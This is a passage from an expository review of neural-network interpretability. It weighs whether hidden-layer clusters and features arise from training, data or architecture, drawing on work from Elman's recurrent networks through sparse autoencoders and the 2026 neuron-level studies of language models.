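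The same mathematics also shows that the critics go too far, because the groups in the hidden layer depend on how the network learns as well as on the data. Saxe and colleagues compared networks that learned the same outputs but started from either small or large random weights. Pairs of networks that started with small weights ended with nearly identical similarities between their hidden vectors, even though their individual units differed, much as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found with NETtalk. Pairs that started with large weights ended with different similarities.

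The groups a network learns also depend on its size. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) notes that a linear network with fewer hidden units than modes learns only the strongest modes. With two hidden units, the network in the example would separate animals from plants but never the canary from the salmon.

For a linear network that predicts the next word from the current one, Σ is the table of how often each word follows every other word. If all the words were equally common, the network would learn the singular vectors of the same statistic that Chater and Conkey clustered.

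### What nonlinear networks add

When each input is a single item with its own unit, a linear network can learn any outputs for those items. A linear network is not enough when the output depends on a combination, such as a person and a relation, or a word and the words before it. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which extends the theory to nonlinear units, notes that deep linear networks can represent only linear mappings. In exclusive-or, with the inputs and output written as −1 and 1, neither input correlates with the output, so Σ contains only zeros and there are no modes to learn.

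A network with logistic units can learn exclusive-or, but Chater and Conkey found that it learned slowly when its starting weights were small. They suggested that this was because the logistic curve is almost straight for small inputs, which makes the network nearly linear at first.

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out how much the type of unit affects whether a network represents a distinction the same way in different contexts. For example, the direction from circle to square might be the same for red shapes as for blue ones. In a linear network, how parallel these directions become depends equally on the structure of the inputs and of the targets, and they become perfectly parallel if either is clean enough. Very wide networks with S-shaped units behave similarly. In networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative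 total input, the structure of the inputs matters more and that of the targets less. The networks of the 1980s mostly used S-shaped logistic units, so the linear theory is probably a better guide to them than to many later networks.

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extended the singular-vector account to language models. They used a table with a row for each word and a column for each context (all the preceding text), which records whether the word ever follows that context. Once the columns are centred, the table's singular vectors describe how a trained model arranges its words. They proved that a model learns the strongest modes first if training minimises squared error, and observed the same order with the error measure language models normally use. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned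 to separate animals from plants before it learned finer classes.

The proofs assume that the model can place each context freely and that its vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words, which is rarely true in practice. A single mode often has no clear meaning, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine the signs of the five to seven strongest modes to pick out classes such as past-tense verbs and proper names.

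*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) is a close modern counterpart to the Edinburgh objection. Other researchers had found that language models arrange concepts hierarchically, with a direction for *animal* and roughly perpendicular refinements for *bird* and *fish*, and had explained this by what the arrangement lets a model do. Nava and Wyart started from the fact that words close together in WordNet, a dictionary organised as a hierarchy of concepts, tend to occur near each other in text. From this alone they derived an arrangement that separates broad categories first and finer ones later. They found it in the word vectors that word2vec, a simple method, produces from co-occurrence statistics, and in the output word vectors of Google's language model Gemma 2B. Their co-occurrence model also approximately reproduced the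 perpendicular refinements.

They conclude that the arrangement "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results show that word statistics are enough to roughly reproduce the observed geometry, so the geometry by itself is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. It is less clear that Gemma acquires the arrangement this way. Their theory covers word2vec, not transformer training, and they compared Gemma with a baseline of randomly shuffled words, which is easy to beat. They also left out ambiguous words, which a model has to interpret from context and for which counts of word pairs are least likely to be enough.

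## The objection that groups appear without any learning

A more radical objection is that some of the grouping exists before training starts. Critics who trace the groups to the training data still accept that the network learned them. Averaging could produce some grouping without learning, because it can make the mean vectors of similar words alike even with random weights. Separately, the feedback loop of a recurrent network can pull together the hidden vectors of sequences that end the same way. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights, called an *untrained baseline*, shows how much of the grouping needs no learning.

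### Plate's warning about averages

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that a hidden vector depends heavily on the preceding words, and that different categories of word have different predecessors. Nouns of the same class have much the same predecessors, so averaging each noun's hidden vectors over all its contexts gives similar means.

A simplified network shows how this works. Near its middle, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4. If the weights are small enough to keep the units on that stretch, the hidden vector is approximately

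**h**(t) = ½ + ¼ [**w** + U**h**(t − 1) + **b**]

Here **w** lists the weights from the current word's input unit, U is the table of weights from the context units, and **b** lists the biases. Across the occurrences of one word only **h**(t − 1) varies, so the word's mean vector is

½ + ¼ [**w** + U**c** + **b**]

where **c** is the average hidden vector just before that word. *Man* and *boy* are interchangeable in Elman's sentences, so apart from chance they have the same **c**, and their means differ only by ¼(**w**_man − **w**_boy). The means of *man* and *chase* differ by

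¼ (**w**_man − **w**_chase) + ¼ U(**c**_man − **c**_chase)

Before training, every **w** is a list of random numbers, and all pairs are about equally far apart. The extra context term therefore puts *man* further from *chase* than from *boy* on average, even though the network has learned nothing.

But the effect may be weak. If the network has 150 hidden units, like Elman's, and its starting weights are normally distributed with variance σ², the squared length of **w**_man − **w**_boy averages 300σ², with a standard deviation of about 35σ² from one pair of words to another. The squared length of the context term must be roughly as large as this variation to show reliably in a tree. The context term also shrinks quickly when the starting weights are small. Halving all the weights halves the difference between the **w**'s but cuts the context term to a quarter, because it halves both U and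 the difference between the **c**'s.

In Chater and Conkey's replication, averages by current word separated nouns from verbs poorly. This is some indirect evidence against the objection, because if averaging alone were enough to produce Elman's tree, it should have produced a good one there too.

### What Elman's checks can rule out

Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual occurrences and check that each lies closer to other occurrences of its own word than to those of other words. Elman's network passed this test, but an untrained network probably would too. All occurrences of *boy* share the same **w**, and when the weights are small, differences in context move the occurrences only slightly. The check shows that the averages represent the occurrences fairly, but it doesn't show that training produced the classes.

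Elman also reported that the upper part of the tree stayed the same without averaging, but leaving out the averaging does not remove the effect of shared contexts. The average squared distance between the occurrences of two words equals the squared distance between their means plus the spread of each word around its own mean. If shared contexts bring the two means together, they also bring the occurrences closer on average.

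The test with the new word *zog* illustrates Plate's mechanism more than it refutes it. If *zog* was clustered next to *boy* because of the context units alone, as seems likely, then the context term was strong enough to put a word in its class. But training had already shaped U, so the context term may have carried learned expectations about the next word, and not just a raw trace of the previous ones. Elman could have separated these possibilities by clustering the same network's hidden vectors before training, but the 1990 paper doesn't include that analysis.

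### Why sequences with the same ending have similar hidden vectors

The second mechanism works on single hidden vectors, without any averaging. Suppose a recurrent network has read two different sequences, which left it with hidden vectors **h**₁ and **h**₂, and now receives the same symbol after both. The input weights and biases add the same amount to the units' total inputs in both cases, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other. What remains is U(**h**₁ − **h**₂). The table U can lengthen a vector at most by a factor ‖U‖, its largest singular value, and the logistic curve is nowhere steeper than 1/4. Therefore

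‖**h**₁(t) − **h**₂(t)‖ ≤ (‖U‖/4) ‖**h**₁(t − 1) − **h**₂(t − 1)‖

If ‖U‖ is below 4, every shared symbol brings the two hidden vectors closer together. Mathematicians call such a mapping a contraction. With ‖U‖ = 2, the distance at least halves each time, so three shared symbols cut it to an eighth of its original value or less.

A single hidden unit with a feedback weight of 2 illustrates this. If one sequence leaves it at 0 and another at 1, and the next symbol contributes −1 to its total input, the activities become 0.27 and 0.73, a difference of 0.46. The difference falls to 0.23 after the same symbol appears a second time, and to 0.11 after a third.

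Even in an untrained network, different symbols have different input weights, which move the hidden vectors to different places. The last symbol therefore decides the main group, the symbol before it decides the subgroup, and so on back through the sequence. A cluster analysis of the network will produce a neat tree whatever task the researcher is studying.

In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén prove that a machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can approximate a contractive network to any desired precision. Conversely, a recurrent network with small weights can simulate any such machine.

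How small the weights must be depends on the size of the network. If the weights in U are random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, a network with 16 hidden units typically has a ‖U‖ of about 2.3, which guarantees contraction. With 150 hidden units, ‖U‖ would be about 7. The network might still contract, because most units are not at the steepest point of the curve, but the inequality no longer guarantees it.

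Contraction explains part of what Elman found inside each word's branch. Occurrences of *boy* at the end of a sentence were grouped by the words before them, as would be expected in an untrained network. Contraction should also group occurrences of *boy* at the start of a sentence this way, but Elman found no such grouping. This suggests that the network learned in training to ignore the previous sentence. However, Elman showed only some of the occurrences, and the greater variety of words before a new sentence could also have contributed to the difference.

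### The Reber-grammar network before and after training

Two years before Elman's paper appeared, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues published a tree from an untrained network of Elman's type. Their strings came from a small finite-state grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used in experiments on implicit learning. Each arrow between the grammar's nodes carries one of five letters, and following the arrows spells strings such as TXS and PTVV. Every letter labels two arrows that lead to different nodes, so the network cannot predict the next letter from the current one alone.

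To follow the course of learning, the researchers used a simplified grammar and 12 training strings. Before training, the hidden vectors already formed one cluster for each letter, subdivided according to the preceding letters. The researchers concluded that the context units naturally tend to encode the path through the grammar, even without error correction. The distances were small, on a scale that reached only 0.6, which they attributed to the small starting weights. They noted that larger starting weights would have made the untrained network encode the path more strongly.

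After 100 training passes, the division by preceding letters had almost disappeared. The first and second S in the grammar produced nearly identical hidden vectors, and the output for the end of the string had an activity of 0.17 after both, although only the second S can end a string. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explained that the code for each letter was still changing from pass to pass. The context units received a copy of this changing code, so the corrections to their weights cancelled out.

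Meanwhile, letters with similar possible successors had moved together. Around pass 700, with the letter codes now stable, the two S's separated again, and the second S joined the second V because the string ends after either. The overall distances had more than doubled.

Contraction explains the tree from before training well, but it cannot explain this one, because contraction groups sequences that end in the same letters. The second S and the second V are different letters that have the same consequence.

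The network trained on 60,000 strings from the full grammar gives a similar result. It had three hidden units, and its hidden vectors were grouped by node, whichever letter had led there. But *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) reports that this close match was the exception. In a network with 15 hidden units, only two nodes had a single cluster. The vectors for the other nodes were split by the previous arrow, which makes no difference to the prediction.

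They describe two pressures on the hidden vectors. A "top-down" pressure from error correction makes vectors similar when they require the same prediction, and a "bottom-up" pressure from the incoming letters makes vectors retain information about the path. Three units can hold little of that information. The top-down pressure was sometimes too strong, and a three-unit network gave almost the same vector to two nodes that allow the same next letters, so it could no longer tell the first S from the second. A network with more units than the task needs can keep more of the structure it had before training. Elman's network had many more units than it needed, so one would expect its tree to show both influences.

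### Kolen's random networks

Later accounts credited the clusters in recurrent networks to training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, set out to show that training was not their source. He ran all the Reber strings of up to eight letters through an untrained network with random weights. It had only two hidden units, so he could plot each hidden vector as a point in a square. The points formed clear clusters, and the cluster tree grouped them by the last two letters the network had read.

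Kolen drew the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a two-unit network a ‖U‖ below 4 more than 99 per cent of the time. In such a network, each letter shrinks the whole square and puts the smaller copy somewhere inside it. Kolen illustrates this with three rules that each halve both coordinates of a point. The first then adds 0.5 to the height, the second adds nothing, and the third adds 0.5 to the horizontal position. After the rules have acted on a point in some order, the quarter of the square where it ends up shows which rule came last, its position within that quarter shows the rule before that, and so on. He found the same kind of organisation in a different type of recurrent network, in which each letter has its own table of feedback weights.

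In Reber's grammar, the last two letters determine the current node. One could therefore label every cluster in a random network with the correct node, and Kolen suggested that training does something similar by adjusting how the output layer uses the hidden vectors. He concluded that the most cited discovery about recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training".

The objection goes too far, even on Kolen's own evidence. A random network gives each node of the grammar several clusters in different places. Strings ending in XS and strings ending in VV both reach the last node, but in Kolen's cluster tree the smallest branch that contains both also contains strings ending in T, which lead elsewhere. The trained three-unit network grouped the XS and VV strings together. Kolen also notes that the output layer, a single layer of weights, works only with certain arrangements of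 clusters, so the network has to form one of them. His result does show that clusters alone are not evidence of learning. A researcher has to show that they differ from the clusters that existed before training.

Kolen accepted that cluster analysis may be suitable for feed-forward networks, which have no loop to apply a contraction repeatedly, so his argument does not apply to Hinton's network or NETtalk. Plate's argument does not apply to Hinton's person codes either, because each code is the response to a single input unit and is not averaged over contexts.

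The objection applies more strongly to NETtalk, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg also clustered averages over many contexts. Before training, each average would be roughly the sum of a random term for the middle letter and an average term for its neighbours. Letter-sound pairs with the same letter would group together because they share the first term, and vowels in the 1987 tree did group by letter. Vowels also tend to have consonants as neighbours, which would make their second terms similar. But neither term would group consonants with similar sounds in an untrained network, which fits Rosenberg's evidence that this part of the tree came from the articulatory targets. A tree made from NETtalk's starting weights would show how much of the remaining structure appears without learning.

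### Working predictors from untrained networks

If an untrained network groups sequences by their recent symbols, the groups should help predict the next symbol, because recent symbols are often a good guide to it. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková built predictors on this principle in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004). They gave a network small random weights, ran a training sequence through it and saved the hidden vectors. They used a standard clustering program to divide these vectors into at most 300 groups, and for each group they counted which symbols came next. To predict the next symbol in a new sequence, they ran the sequence through the same network, found the group of the current hidden vector and used that group's counts.

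One test sequence recorded the changing intensity of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols. The other came from an artificial language in which 1 and 2 work like opening brackets and 3 and 4 like their respective closing brackets, as in 1243. A predictor may need a symbol from far back in the sequence to predict the correct closing bracket.

The comparison included Markov models with a variable memory, which predict from counts of what followed the last few symbols and use a longer context only where it helps. These are the scores on new data, where 0 is perfect and 1 is what guessing evenly among the four symbols would give:

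| Predictor | Laser | Nested brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Groups from an untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Best possible | not known | 0.48 |

On the laser sequence, the groups from an untrained network achieved about 97 per cent of the trained network's improvement over guessing. On the nested brackets they achieved two-thirds, and training brought the network close to the best possible score. We would expect this difference from contraction, which steadily erases the early symbols needed for the brackets.

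Only the network is untrained here. The counts come from the training sequence, so the predictor as a whole has learned from data. The random network sorts past inputs, and the statistics of the sequence determine the predictions. In such cases, the objections about architecture and training data both apply.

Tiňo and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Kolen. They considered the clusters present before training meaningful because they correspond to the contexts that a Markov model would use. But to measure how much a recurrent network has learned, a researcher should compare it with a variable-memory Markov model and with a predictor extracted from the same network before training. Training added very little on the laser sequence, but if the network had been compared only with random guessing, nearly all of its performance would have been attributed to training.

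### Clusters compared with known states

The clusters of a trained network are easier to judge if the correct groups are known in advance. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 59 artificial languages. Each language had a known automaton, a machine with a small number of states like the nodes of Reber's grammar. They analysed the 1,350 networks that were at least 80 per cent accurate. For every hidden vector, they recorded the state the automaton would be in at that point.

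To score a cluster, they calculated its ambiguity:

ambiguity = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to one state, the sum runs over all states, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states. A cluster with vectors from only one state scores 0, and an even mixture of all states scores 1. With four states, a cluster divided evenly between two of them scores 0.5.

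Ambiguity fell as the networks became more accurate during training. The rank correlation between the two was −0.87 for networks of Elman's type and stronger for two later designs. If the clusters came only from the architecture, we would not expect them to match the automaton better as the network learned the task.

Recognizing a language can also require information that contraction destroys. One example is the language of sequences with an even number of 1s. Two sequences can share their last twenty symbols and still need opposite answers, but a contractive network would put them close together. Clean clusters for the two answers would therefore be much better evidence of learning than clean clusters for Reber's grammar, where the last two letters are enough to determine the group.

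The match was far from complete. One common clustering method gave unambiguous clusters in 58 per cent of the networks, but only when allowed eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states. Another method did better, but it divided about 2,500 vectors into as many as 1,500 clusters, which makes a perfect score almost trivial. A linear classifier could separate the states perfectly in 91 per cent of cases, but it had been given the correct states. Its success is therefore weak evidence against Kolen, who had argued that one can always attach the right labels afterwards.

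The published version, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024), adds context-free languages, which allow nesting of the kind found in relative clauses. The clusters matched much less well for these languages, and the researchers doubt that clustering is reliable for networks that process natural language. Cluster analysis thus works best for languages with a limited number of states, and an untrained network already does quite well for some of them.

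### Untrained baselines for language models

The same question has arisen again with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal vectors using only a few active units from a very large pool. Researchers hope each unit, called a latent, tracks one understandable feature.

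In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model then wrote a description of a latent based on the text that activated it. The description scored well if it helped the language model tell correctly marked examples from wrongly marked ones.

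In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed even the word's identity. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of many features that each appear rarely, and that a random network largely preserves or even strengthens this structure.

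They did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) excited each latent. In the random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in the later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract features. Similarly, the Reber-grammar network's vectors were grouped by letter before training and by what the letters predict after training. In both cases the untrained network's activations reflect its input, which is enough to raise a score that rewards any recognisable pattern.

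The result has exceptions. Earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random versions of single-layer models and of models trained on chess games. Within the Pythia family, the random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find no learned features in trained models. They recommend random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

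Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Some of these restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's answers. This comparison tests whether the autoencoder has to learn its features to score well, not whether the language model learned them.

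The closest matches mostly came from the least random version, which allowed each feature's direction to move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. Training could therefore determine as much as 36 per cent of the direction's squared length. When the directions could not move, the editing score dropped to around 0.6.

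## Whether a feature lies in one unit or in a pattern across units

The early analyses differ on where in the hidden layer a feature is. Hinton identified single units for nationality and generation. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that many of NETtalk's hidden units were highly active only for certain letters, sounds or letter-sound pairs, but they could clearly label only a few and could not match units across networks. Elman held that one unit's activity may mean nothing by itself.

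Part of the disagreement is about what "distributed" means. In the chapter by Hinton and colleagues, a pattern of active units represents a chimpanzee, but each unit stands for a "microfeature" of it that could be named. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took a stronger position in 1988. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (Piercey and Dawson, 1999) explains his position as the view that one unit's activity can't be understood without the activity of the others, and that only a collection of units represents something a person would name.

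### Why single units can be special

A network can represent a feature that no single unit tracks, even with only two units and two features. In this example, nationality is 1 for English and −1 for Italian, and generation is 1 for old and −1 for young. In the aligned code, unit 1 tracks nationality and unit 2 tracks generation. Rotating the activation vectors by 45 degrees gives the rotated code, in which unit 1 is (nationality + generation)/√2 and unit 2 is (generation − nationality)/√2.

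| Person | Aligned code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| English, old | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| English, young | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Italian, old | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Italian, young | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

In the rotated code, unit 1 has the same activity for a young English person and an old Italian, so it tracks neither nationality nor generation. Unit 2 also tracks neither, but both features can be recovered from the two units together. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 and dividing by √2 gives nationality, and adding them and dividing by √2 gives generation. In both codes, people who share one feature are 2 apart and people who share neither are 2.83 apart, so a cluster analysis would produce the same tree for both.

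If the units were linear, the next layer's weights could undo the rotation exactly, so error correction would favor neither code. Hinton's weight decay removed weights that were not needed for the task, but it would not by itself line features up with units, because rotating the hidden layer leaves the sum of the squared weights the same.

The logistic function makes single units special because it acts on each one separately. It keeps every activity between 0 and 1, so the hidden vectors of two units lie inside a square. The aligned code can put the four people near the corners, with neighbours about 1 apart. The rotated code fits inside the square only if it shrinks until its points are at the midpoints of the sides, where neighbours are 0.71 apart. The output weights then have to be about 1.4 times as large to have the same effect. This gives the aligned code an advantage, but it doesn't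 guarantee that each unit tracks something people have a name for, since a unit that comes on for anyone who is English or old also uses the ends of its range.

A narrow layer can push a network towards representing a feature in one unit or in a pattern across units. In Hinton's network, it favoured shared features such as nationality. But if a task needs more features than there are units, some units must help represent several features. English spelling probably has too many regularities and exceptions for NETtalk's 80 hidden units to represent each with its own unit, which would help explain why most of the units had several roles.

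### Bands within one unit's activity

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, examined hidden units at every level of activity, whereas a unit's label usually describes only the inputs that excite it strongly. They trained a network on a set of short logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", to report each argument's type and whether it was valid. Berkeley's *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* reports that there were 576 arguments and that the network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. The hidden units were "value units", whose activity follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at one particular total input.

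After training, the researchers froze the weights, presented all the arguments again and plotted each hidden unit's activity for each argument as a dot along a line. The dots often gathered in separate bands. For each band, the researchers looked for inputs that had the same value in every argument in that band, and for pairs of inputs that were always equal or always opposite.

Unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each. Its mean activity was 0.03 when the connective was "or", 0.11 when it was "if ... then" and 0.82 when it was "not both ... and". A researcher who listed only the inputs that strongly excited this unit would have called it a detector for "not both" and missed that it also separated the other two connectives.

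Most units were harder to interpret. Unit 3 was close to zero for 456 arguments that had no such property in common. It was almost fully active for 86 others, in which the first letter of the first premise reappeared in the conclusion and the second letter reappeared in the second premise. Combinations of bands were easier to interpret. In each of the ten units, all valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" fell into a single band, and the properties of those ten bands nearly matched the textbook rule. They omitted only the requirement that B be negated in the same way in the first premise and the conclusion, which the limited training set made unnecessary.

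Berkeley took this as a sign that the difference between symbols and the activity of single units is smaller than Smolensky had supposed. Piercey and Dawson called that conclusion premature. They trained a network with six hidden value units on a variant of Hinton's task, with six families of identical structure and 312 questions. Two units coded the family. The bands of the other four covered groups of questions, and the network had to combine bands from different units to identify a person. For example, when the network is asked who Victoria's father is, one unit's activity falls in a band that contains only questions about the parents of Victoria and her counterparts in the other families. Another unit's activity falls in a band for all the questions with male answers. Together with the family, these two bands leave only one person. Because the input code already contained family, sex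 and generation, the study can help show where a network puts such features but can't show whether it can discover them.

Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, found both single-unit codes and codes spread across units in one small network. Its four hidden value units learned to classify 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms as edible or not. The high activation bands of one unit contained only foul-smelling mushrooms, which are poisonous. But no single unit represented "edible". For 4,064 of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, all four units stayed in their lowest bands, so the network in effect classified a mushroom as edible when no unit signalled that it was poisonous. Identifying the other 144 required a combination of two units. Some bands also had very long descriptions, which can be exact without matching anything a person would call one feature. For example, one specified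 the gills, stalk, veil and ring, along with several conditions linking bruises, odour and spore colour.

Dawson and Medler add that bands were not typical of logistic units, the kind that Hinton, Sejnowski and Rosenberg, and Elman used. A logistic unit is strongly active for every total input above a certain level, whereas a value unit is strongly active only within a narrow range. Inputs with nearly the same total are more likely to have something in common, which may explain the difference. The bands are therefore good evidence that single units of a suitable type can be readable, but weak evidence about the three famous networks.

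### Comparing networks by distances

If features are patterns, researchers need a way to compare the patterns of networks whose units do not match. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had argued that this was impossible without establishing that the networks' dimensions mean the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that it is enough to compare the distances between hidden vectors. With m inputs, each network has m(m − 1)/2 such distances, one for each pair of inputs. The similarity of two networks is the correlation between their lists of distances. Rotating one network's hidden vectors or stretching them all by the same factor does not change this similarity, and the networks can have different numbers of units. The aligned and rotated codes in the table above have a similarity of exactly 1.

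Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on 627 colour samples, described by how much light each reflects at different wavelengths. Networks with three hidden units learned to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the inputs in four ways and trained five networks on each code. Correlations between networks that shared an input code were above 0.87. For three of the codes, correlations between networks with different codes were also above 0.8. The fourth code numbered the samples in order, and its networks correlated somewhat less with the rest.

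The method measures the kind of agreement that Sejnowski and Rosenberg had judged by eye from their three trees. But the agreement has a similar weakness as evidence, because all the networks learned the same five labels. Any network that groups samples by colour will have short distances within each colour and long ones between colours, which is enough for a substantial correlation. Some of the agreement was also present in the inputs. Before any training, two of the codes had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and a third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both.

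Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead researchers about mechanism. Distances also cannot show whether single units carry features, because the method was designed to ignore which unit does what.

Matching units remained difficult in later networks. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) therefore used a method that finds weighted sums of units in one network that rise and fall with weighted sums in another. By this measure, wider networks reached more similar solutions than narrower ones, and networks that generalised reached more similar solutions than those that memorised their training data.

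### More features than units

When a code is rotated, reversing the rotation always gives each feature its own unit. By 2022, the stronger idea that networks represent more features than they have units, called *superposition*, had become standard. Under superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own unit.

Suppose a layer of two units represents three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the hidden vector is (1, 0). A later layer can check for each feature by multiplying the hidden vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the products. The total is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, and units that output zero for negative totals change each −0.5 to 0. When the first two features are present together, the total for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best if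 features rarely occur together.

Superposition could explain why some units respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron, or hidden unit, in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to extract features from patterns across units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace the idea that concepts need not line up with neurons to Smolensky's work in 1986. But they found that a language model's neurons give as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does.

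### The neuron studies of 2026

Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the original evidence for superposition, rejected the idea in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper reports an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

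Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the improved version. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. If this holds widely, narrowing a layer makes its features coarser without making its units harder to interpret.

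The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. In 2023 an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, though models and methods have changed since. Cammarata acknowledges that the share varies with how many weak activations are included and how broadly "one thing" is defined. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as growth from a single job, but someone who saw only the final list of inputs might count two. An imaginative rater can connect almost any two topics, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the score the same raters give to random mixtures.

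Predictions leave less room for loose interpretation. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons in a related model to another model acting as a judge. The judge distinguished text that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that they considered repairable.

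Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, the computation for one token is still a pattern across a very large number of neurons.

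Most labels describe what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the output. They explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds the same vector to the model's running total, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 adds "John" in text about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

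NETtalk's mixed units might also look simpler when described by their effect on the output. A unit that responded to both *k* and the hard *c* could have been pushing the output towards a single sound, even though it would seem to have two roles if described by the letters it responded to.

### What would settle the dispute

Examining a network one unit at a time misses any feature that has no unit of its own, so the number of units with a single meaning does not show how many features have their own unit. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Similarly, Hinton's network represents Colin with a pattern across six units but *English* mostly with one. A network can therefore have both readable units and distributed representations, and whether a feature lies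 in one unit or in a pattern has to be determined for each feature.

For a feature defined in advance, one can compare how well the best single unit and the best weighted sum of all the units detect it, on inputs not used to choose either. In the aligned code above, a single unit identifies the nationality of all four people. In the rotated code, a single unit with one threshold identifies at most three of the four correctly, while a weighted sum still identifies all four. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as expected if some of the information is spread across neurons.

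Researchers could test whether units are special by mixing real units with randomly rotated directions and having people label both without knowing which is which, under rules fixed beforehand. If the real units were no easier to label, the architecture would have given them no special role. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their baselines, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure. Retrained copies of Hinton's network would suit the same test because the network's features have agreed names and each copy has only six person-coding units to label.

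## Whether the network uses the structure that the analysis finds

A hidden layer can contain a feature that does not affect the output, and a cluster tree cannot show whether a feature affects it. Several researchers of the period recognized this and included the outgoing weights in their calculations. Some also removed units or damaged weights to see the effect, which is closer to how researchers test such claims now.

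### A clear tree with no effect on the output

Suppose a network has two hidden units and one output unit. The weight from unit 1 to the output is 0, the weight from unit 2 is 20, and the output's bias is −10.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total input to output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.12 |

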